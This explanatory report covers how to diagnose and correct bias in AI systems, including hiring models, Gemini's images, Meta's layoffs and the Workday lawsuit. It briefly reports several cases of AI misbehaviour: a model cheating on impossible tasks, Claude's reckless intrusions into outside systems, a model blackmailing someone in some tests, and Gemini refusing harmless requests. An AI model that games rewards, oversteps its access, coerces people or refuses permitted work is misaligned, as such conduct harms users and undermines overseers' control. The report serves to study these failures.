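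The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Anthropic has since given METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. To settle the cause, investigators would also need to retrain a model without the tasks that rewarded cheating and repeat the test in a sealed environment. If the new model stopped when a task proved impossible, the rewards would be the most likely cause. If it still looked for a way out, investigators would need to examine other possible causes, starting with the text it had learned from and the instructions it received.

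## How the diagnosis changes the remedy

If a company's hiring program favours men, the right fix depends on why. If the program copied the company's recruiters, it needs to learn from something other than their past decisions. If the developers rewarded unbroken employment, they need a better measure of merit. If the program learned to look for a contest listed mostly by students at two universities, it needs examples of good programmers from elsewhere.

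The table gives the first remedy to try for each diagnosis. Bias amplification has its own row because it is often easier to repair, even when the pattern itself came from copying people or from a bad proxy.

| Diagnosis | First remedy | Who can apply it | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful imitation | Train on a different target or different data, or reform the human practice and retrain on the new decisions | The developer, or the institution whose decisions the system copied | On the same cases, the model's gap falls well below the old human baseline |
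| Specification failure | Replace the proxy label or reward with a measure closer to the intended behaviour | The developer, with people who can judge the real aim, such as doctors | The system does better on a measure it was not trained on |
| Misgeneralisation | Add the missing kinds of case to training and testing | The developer, though customers can run their own tests | Performance holds up on kinds of case kept out of training |
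| Bias amplification | Change the sampling settings or cut-off, or recalibrate the scores so that a predicted 30% chance comes true 30% of the time | Often the company using the system | The output gap matches the gap in the data, at the settings in actual use |

Reforming the human practice reduces the program's bias slowly. Suppose recruiters with a gap of 12 percentage points improve until their gap is 3. A program that learned from their old decisions still has a gap of 12. If the company retrains it a year later on nine years of old decisions and one year of new ones, with equal numbers of applicants each year, the average gap in the data is (9 × 12 + 3) / 10, or about 11 points. To match the recruiters' new gap, the company has to discard the old decisions, which may leave too few to train on.

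### Do the remedies work?

Replacing bad examples may work better than deleting them. Goodfire's researchers reduced OLMo 2's harmful compliance more by swapping the labels on the worst answer pairs than by removing those pairs. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories about well-behaved AI had a larger effect than filtering out discussion of AI. A model trained without the bad examples still learns its behaviour from other data, and good examples give it an alternative to learn. This pattern is tentative because Tice and colleagues trained each model once and neither team set out to compare deletion with replacement.

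The best evidence that correcting a proxy label works is still the health algorithm, where a new label removed most of the disparity. There is less evidence for repairs to faulty rewards. Shapira and colleagues, for example, haven't yet trained a model with their penalty on agreement.

More varied training clearly helped the agent in the coin game, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Developers of a general assistant can't list every situation it will meet. Anthropic's work on blackmail is more encouraging in this respect, because stories that didn't involve blackmail helped reduce it, but the model still blackmailed someone in about one test in five.

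Changing a cut-off takes much less work than any of these, and it removed nearly all the measured amplification in the program that labelled people in photographs. But a setting can affect several things at once. For example, a higher temperature makes a chatbot exaggerate common patterns less, but also makes it more likely to choose a wrong word.

### Removing race and gender inside a model

An employer who rents a language model can't retrain it, so the obvious remedy is an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and included one in every hiring prompt. Even so, gaps of up to 12 points appeared when the prompts contained realistic company details.

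They then tried changing the model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers called activations. The method has four steps, described here for race:

1. Run the model on simple invented texts that signal one race or the other, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its usual spread, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the model's activity differs by race.
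3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model reads a real résumé, shift each activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint: v′ = v + (b − v·u)u.

Suppose texts with White names average 11 along u and texts with Black names average 7, so b is 9. A résumé at 10.6 moves down by 1.6, and one at 7.2 moves up by 1.8. Both end at 9, so they no longer differ in this direction. The parts of the model's representation at right angles to u, which should include most of the applicant's experience, stay the same.

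Using the midpoint matters because some models, such as Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers when Karvonen and Marks set the value to zero instead. In the example, zero is far from any value the model normally encounters.

After the edit, race and gender gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit worked on real résumés even though the directions came from invented texts. In settings where the models had shown no bias, their average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemma-2 and Mistral lost less than 0.5% and the Gemma-3 models lost between 1% and 3.7%. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and carried over poorly to new prompt templates, so success depends on the editing method.

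This is the best recent evidence that a remedy can work without a diagnosis, because nobody had to know where the bias came from. But whether it works does depend on how the bias affects the score. If a program scores women lower because it detects their gender, neutralising gender should help. If it scores them lower for career breaks, most of the gap will remain, because the break is still on the résumé. The health algorithm never used race as an input, so there was no racial signal to remove.

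An investigator could use the edit as a test. If a gap remains afterward, it probably depends on some other input. The test wouldn't settle whether the program copied its bias from people, since recruiters may dislike career breaks too.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Engineers often respond to a model's mistakes by giving it more data, which helps with some failures but makes others worse. Suppose a program is learning from recruiters whose decisions show a gap of 12 points, and it has learned their preference only roughly, with a gap of 8. Training it on more of their decisions will bring its gap closer to 12.

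A program trained on a bad proxy gets worse in a similar way. Suppose 20% of the women who apply and 8% of the men have taken a career break, and the program rejects anyone it recognises as having taken one. If it recognises half the breaks, it rejects 10% of the women and 4% of the men for this reason, a gap of 6 points. An improved version that recognises every break has a gap of 12 points. Its accuracy on the company's own test also rises, so the engineers would reasonably think the repair had worked. More data would help the version trained on coding tests only if the data included applicants from other universities.

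A repair at the wrong stage can also look successful for a while. In the earlier example of a language model that had learned that 70% of nurses are women, a temperature of 0.5 raised the share in its output to about 84%. A developer who wants 70% and blames the data might cut the women among the nurses in the training text to 60.4%. At a temperature of 0.5 the output is then

0.604² / (0.604² + 0.396²) ≈ 70%

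The output now looks right, but the model has learned a false proportion. A customer who uses it at a temperature of 1 gets 60%, and one who uses it near 0 still gets almost 100%. Changing the temperature instead would have left the learned proportion unchanged.

Mistaking the direction of a bias is even more harmful. The later models in the résumé audits favoured Black applicants. An employer who assumed these models had copied the usual human bias against Black applicants, and gave those applicants extra points to compensate, would have widened the gap.

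In incidents with agents, a wrong diagnosis can leave the dangerous habit in place. Anthropic first explained Claude's intrusions into outside systems as something close to an operational failure. The natural remedy for that is to set up the test network properly, which would prevent the same accident but not correct the recklessness that Anthropic later identified.

### Gemini's images of people

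The best-known example of a correction that itself had to be corrected comes from Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 Gemini began creating images of people, and users who asked for German soldiers of the 1940s received pictures of Black and Asian soldiers. Google disabled the generation of images of people later that month. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the fault in a company blog post of 23 February, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

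Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which users may want when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog. By Raghavan's account, the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

It is reasonable to read the tuning as a correction for copied bias, though Raghavan didn't describe it that way. Image generators were known to repeat and exaggerate the lopsided patterns in their training pictures, and showing a range of people is the obvious fix.

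However, Gemini was meant to show a mixture of people for "a lawyer" but a historically plausible picture for a soldier in a given army and year. If Google trained it towards a target that rewarded variety everywhere, the new fault was a specification failure, because that target fits the first request but not the second. If Google instead tuned Gemini on sound examples that happened to include only everyday requests, the fault was misgeneralisation. Raghavan's post doesn't give enough detail to decide between the two.

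In either case, tests on lawyers and dog walkers would have found nothing wrong. To check a correction for bias, developers need to test it on requests where the pattern should change and on requests where it should stay the same.

### Working through an incident: Meta's layoffs

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1584* concerns layoffs at Meta in May 2026. Twenty-six employees allege that AI-assisted systems helped rank and select people for dismissal, and that the process disproportionately affected those who had taken or requested medical, pregnancy, parental or family leave. Meta denies that AI made the decisions, and the cause of any disparity is not public.

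Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that the employees allege the company drew on several sources in choosing whom to lay off: productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content and messages, dashboards showing how much each person used AI, and AI-assisted performance reviews. A Meta human resources director declared that business leaders had made the selections using criteria such as job level, tenure, skills and past performance ratings.

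Before looking for a cause, an investigator would have to establish that Meta laid off people who had taken leave at a higher rate than people who hadn't. That would require the layoff rates of both groups within the same jobs and levels. The 26 employees can't establish the difference, because they are about 0.3% of those laid off and all of them had taken leave. If a tenth of Meta's staff had taken leave in the relevant period (an invented figure), about 800 of the 8,000 people laid off would be leave-takers by chance alone.

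If leave-takers did lose their jobs more often, there are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful imitation: a system learned from managers who marked down people for taking leave | Managers' own ratings show the same gap, even for people who requested leave but missed little work | Compare the ratings of people with equal output who did and didn't request leave | Stop training on those ratings, and change how managers rate people |
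| Specification failure: the score counts total output, which stops during leave | The penalty grows with the weeks missed, whatever the reason for the absence | Recalculate the scores using only time at work | Measure output over time at work |
| Misgeneralisation: the target is fair, but the system learned to predict it from people who were present throughout | Scores are accurate for people who were present throughout and too low for those who returned partway | Compare scores with fair assessments of both groups | Add people returning from leave to the training data, and test on them separately |
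| Amplification: a strict cut-off magnifies a small difference | The gap is small in the scores, large in the layoffs, and changes with the cut-off | Repeat the selection with other cut-offs | Treat nearly equal scores as ties |
| No AI influence, as Meta maintains | Selections don't follow the AI scores once the declared criteria are taken into account | Check who saw the scores, and compare them with the selections | Examine the human criteria, starting with past ratings |

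The published allegations fit specification failure best. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes the employees' claim that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave. According to the law firm Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, one employee alleges that her AI-adoption score dropped because the system counted her leave as a gap instead of excluding it from the measurement period.

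Suppose two engineers each make 4 code changes for each week they work, and their company counts the changes over 26 weeks. The one who works throughout makes 104. The one who takes 12 weeks of leave makes 56 and looks little more than half as productive. Dividing by weeks worked gives both a score of 4.

That fix removes the average penalty, but people who took leave would still lose their jobs more often because the company has less evidence about them. Suppose every engineer is equally productive, averaging 4 changes a week with a week-to-week standard deviation of 2, and the company dismisses anyone who averages less than 3.5. Over 26 weeks, the average has a standard deviation of 2/√26 ≈ 0.39, so about 10% of engineers fall below the line through bad luck. Over 14 weeks, the standard deviation is 2/√14 ≈ 0.53, and about 17% fall below it, which is 1.7 times as many. Using each person's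 most recent 26 weeks *at work* would solve this for those who had worked there long enough.

One allegation seems to point towards human prejudice. Ortutay and Olson report that a manager allegedly warned a man that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. If managers generally held leave against people, a system trained on their ratings would copy that bias, and adjusting the output scores wouldn't be enough. But a sympathetic manager who knew how the scores worked might have given the same warning.

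Meta's statement that people made the decisions doesn't rule out the other explanations either. Its stated criteria included past performance ratings, so any penalty for leave in those ratings would have carried over into the layoffs. Meta has denied factoring AI usage into performance reviews, but managers could have marked people down for absence without using AI.

People can also repeat a system's mistakes when they formally make the decision. Hoffmann describes software that checked recordings of an English test for British visas to find people who had sat it for someone else. It flagged 97% of the recordings over three years, which should have been a sign that something was wrong. Human reviewers still classed more than half of the tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas on that basis.

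The employees can't run the tests in the table. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (Wiessner, 2026) quotes the judge as saying "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that in July the judge ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four employees who hold work visas. Four explanations might expose an improper use of AI, but they can't reveal a difference in rates.

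Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the judge indicated in August that the employees could pursue an independent audit through arbitration. Auditors with access to the scores, leave dates and selections could run most of the tests. But arbitration is confidential, so even if the auditors found the cause, other employees and companies might never learn it.

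### What organisations do after incidents

Public reports seldom show whether an organisation matched its remedy to a cause. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the responses described in one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three incident collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The model found at least one response in 6,902 entries (71%).

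The researchers sorted the responses using a list of mitigations from MIT, to which they had to add nine types, including switching off a feature, court action, compensation, investigation and denial. The added types make up about 40% of all the labels, and more than three quarters of the classified entries have at least one. Most of the added types limit the damage or settle who pays for it, without changing the training target.

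The responses to an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, for example, included removing more than 50 channels, withdrawing advertising from over 3.5 million videos and using machine learning to find harmful ones. These steps act on the videos without changing the objective of the app's recommendations, so they would fit any diagnosis equally well. The headline reported that the app was still showing such videos, although some of the measures may have been too recent to have much effect.

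News reports probably understate how often companies retrain their systems. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that retraining and other engineering fixes usually happen out of public view, while lawsuits and apologies make the news. For the AI Incident Database, they used the first report linked to each incident, which journalists may well have written before anyone had found the cause. The researchers had a second language model check 375 of the extracted statements, and it rated 87% as faithful to the articles.

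The figures also don't show which responses worked, because an announced fix counts as a response whether or not the company carried it out. The researchers regard denial as harmful because it can delay the information that regulators and the public need. That is true when the organisation is at fault. But their labels can't distinguish a false denial from an accurate one, so Meta's response to the lawsuit would receive the same label either way.

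### Correcting outputs without knowing the cause

There is a good practical case for correcting a harm without knowing its cause. Investigations take months, and many organisations can't inspect the models they use. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, well before it published a fuller explanation. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias to low levels with an internal edit, although the origin of the bias is still unknown.

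Some corrections help even with faults that nobody has detected. Hoffmann recommends that organisations using AI let people challenge its decisions and have a person review them. In Arkansas, the software that calculated hours of home care got them wrong for more than 19% of recipients. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A working complaints procedure could have revealed the error sooner, whether it came from copied human bias or a faulty rule.

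The usual reply is that such corrections fail in new settings. The instructions against discrimination worked in simple prompts but failed once the prompts named a company. Showing a variety of people suited Gemini's images of dog walkers but not its images of historical soldiers. Popchanovska and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that training on human feedback may hide bad behaviour without removing it.

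The internal edit is a counterexample to that reply, since it kept working where instructions had failed. It acts on the signal directly, so a developer doesn't have to anticipate every kind of prompt. But the developer must first decide which signal to remove, and the experiments covered race and gender. Someone who wanted to protect people returning from leave would have to find out whether the system was reacting to the leave, the lower output or a manager's rating.

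Direct correction is therefore a sensible first response when a system is harming people now, but the organisation can't easily predict when the correction will stop working. An employer that removes every sign of leave from its records but keeps ranking people by total output would still dismiss the engineer with 56 code changes before the one with 104.

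## Legal responsibility for copied bias

In American law, a company has a poor defence if it says that its hiring program only copied what its recruiters had always done, because what the recruiters did may have been illegal too. But copying can change which claim a rejected applicant can bring, whom she can sue and what she has to prove.

### Different treatment and unequal effects

American employment law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of race, sex, age or another protected trait, and the applicant has to show intent. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but affects groups unequally and that the employer can't justify, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

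A recruiter who rejects women because they are women commits disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. If a program trained on that recruiter's decisions rejects the same women, they may have only a disparate-impact claim, which does not require intent. The program has no motive, and the managers who installed it may not have known about the recruiter's prejudice. The women could still have a disparate-treatment claim if somebody chose those decisions as the training target in order to keep women out, or if the program openly uses sex in its score.

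*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the employer's needs without the significant effect, and that the employer refused to adopt. The three versions of the hiring program would fare differently:

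| Step | Copied the recruiters | Rewarded unbroken employment | Misread applicants from other universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | Fewer women shortlisted | The same | The same |
| Justification | The employer must show that the recruiters' choices predicted good work | The employer must show that people without career breaks make better engineers | Coding skill is easy to justify, but the employer must show that the scores measure it for these applicants |
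| Alternative | Train on a sound measure of performance | Score skill directly | Add these applicants to the training data |

The applicant has to show that the program caused the gap, but not where the program's bias came from. The origin matters more in the later steps. A close match with the recruiters' decisions shows that a program predicts those decisions, but not that it predicts good work. At the third step, the most persuasive evidence would be an experiment like the one on the health algorithm, where changing the label shrank the disparity.

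The cause of the bias also affects which repairs are lawful. An employer that assumes its program copied a prejudice against women and gives every woman extra points risks a disparate-treatment claim from men. Since 1991, federal law has specifically forbidden adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. Choosing a better training target carries less legal risk.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down for all of them, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his complaint, which alleges that the screening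 tools reflect employers' biases and rely on biased training data. He is largely alleging, then, that the tools copied human bias.

Workday argued that the law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, but ruled that it could be liable as an *agent* of the employers because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its product to filter out older applicants, since the spreadsheet would only carry out the employer's decision.

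Lin supported this with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about the screening couldn't be accused of intentional discrimination. Unless agents could be liable, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

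The disparate-impact claims survived, partly because of the allegations about training data, but the claims of intentional discrimination did not. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the precedents Lin applied, knowing about an effect does not amount to intending it. A vendor that keeps selling a program after learning that it has copied a prejudice has therefore not necessarily committed intentional discrimination.

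Lin was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible. A hundred rejections in a row are weaker evidence than they seem without the success rate of similar applicants for comparison. If similar applicants pass the first screening 10% of the time and each decision is independent, the probability of 100 straight rejections is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If they pass 2% of the time, it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

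In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she rejected Workday's objection that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. A single trial would be harder to justify if each employer's version of the tools copied that employer's own recruiters, because the bias would then vary between employers. If the bias in all the versions came from shared training data, the applicants would have a common complaint.

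Several rulings followed in 2026. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not just employees, bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That addresses direct use of those traits, but a program can also copy a prejudice through details that correlate with them, such as an applicant's college, graduation date or career breaks.

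Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin let one applicant argue that the tools had inferred poor health from indirect signals such as medical leave. She also let claims under California's civil rights law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday is answerable for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin rejected a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, both of which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

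In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

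### After the federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates workplace discrimination, had earlier supported Mobley's case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC relied on its since-deleted guidance on hiring algorithms. In September 2025 the commission told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation.

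One of those investigations concerned Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver who said that the company's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and so hurt women more than men. She sued the EEOC for dropping the investigation. Maatman and colleagues report that in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that she had no standing to challenge that decision, but suggested that she could sue Amazon herself.

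The order changed enforcement but left the statutes in place, so private suits such as Mobley's can continue. The change matters especially when a system faithfully copies human bias, because applicants then tend to be left with the one type of claim that the EEOC has stopped investigating. Without the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records, applicants have to seek those records through the courts at their own expense.

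Some states have passed their own rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Under a Connecticut law in force since October 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's tests for bias, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

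### European rules on data and incidents

The EU's AI Act regulates hiring programs before anyone complains. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their providers to look for, prevent and correct bias in the data that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Data that accurately record recruiters' decisions could therefore still fall short of this requirement if those decisions were biased. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure, such as whether a proxy label measures what they intend it to, and to use data that represent the people the system will judge. These duties relate to all three diagnoses, but the Act doesn't require providers to say which one applies.

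Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days, and to investigate it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring could qualify. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would preserve the version an investigator needs to rerun.

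These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the requirements for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027. The duty to investigate will probably have little effect on hiring programs before then, since it applies only to high-risk systems. A program already on the market by that date won't have to meet the requirements unless its design changes significantly.

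The amending law now makes one kind of evidence easier to collect. Testing for racial bias requires knowing applicants' race, which European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. A limited permission to use such data was previously meant for providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to companies that use those systems and to other AI systems. *Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets strict conditions. Other data must be inadequate, and the company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. No other party may have access to the data, so an outside investigator may be unable to repeat the test. It is also unclear whether the permission, which is for detecting bias in AI systems, covers measuring the bias of the recruiters they replaced.

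### New York's ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires much less. Employers that use automated hiring tools must tell candidates about the tool, have an independent auditor test it every year, and publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a program shortlists 42% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/42, or about 0.71. For tools that only give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

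The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no explanation of a low one. All three versions of the hiring program could have a published ratio of 0.71. Still, an auditor can calculate the ratio without training records or a human baseline, and applicants can read it. But the ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would provide no evidence about Mobley's original claims of age and disability discrimination.

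Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. Officials had misrouted complaints and checked the published audits only superficially.

### No worse than people

There is a serious argument for accepting a biased program if people are at least as biased. If recruiters put women at a 12-percentage-point disadvantage and the program puts them at an 8-point disadvantage, forbidding the program sends applicants back to the recruiters and makes things worse for women. Some real models may be less biased than the program in this example. Four models that Gao and colleagues audited showed no clear racial gap, whereas large employers favoured White names by about 2 points.

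This is a good argument about which screener to choose, but the first step of an American disparate-impact case compares women with men under the current practice, regardless of the old practice's results. An improvement from 12 points to 8 can therefore still leave an unlawful gap. The comparison with the old recruiters could help the employer at the third step, where an applicant would gain nothing by proposing them as a less discriminatory alternative.

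Averages also hide the effect of many employers using the same program. Suppose a well-qualified woman applies to ten companies, and each company's recruiters have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten instead use one program that wrongly rejects 30% of applicants like her and always gives her the same result, she has a 30% chance of ten rejections. The expected number of interviews is seven in both cases, so the program is no worse than the recruiters by the usual measure, even though she is far more likely to get no interviews at all.

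Real cases fall between these extremes. Recruiters at different companies share prejudices, and companies can set up the same software differently. Workday says its three disputed tools came from two companies, used different training data and work only when a customer switches them on. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed tool and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the argument that a long run of rejections points to a shared program. It doesn't settle the matter, because most applications fail anyway. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of similar applicants at the two groups of employers.

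Another reply is that a copied decision can look neutral. A manager who sees a low score may not suspect that it repeats a former colleague's prejudice, and the applicant has no one to accuse. The employer can blame the vendor's software, while the vendor can say the employer made the decision. Lin's ruling on agents and Connecticut's law both limit this evasion.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. A recruiter can hide a motive or be unaware of it, and nobody can rerun last year's interview with a different applicant. A program's builders must choose what it predicts and what data it learns from, and an investigator can examine those choices and test the program on altered résumés. The argument depends on laws that require companies to keep the training data, the stated objective and the programs, and to give investigators access to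 them.

The Workday case shows how far practice is from those conditions. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday had no right to obtain on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs did get don't include age, and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend having lawyers direct bias tests to keep them confidential.
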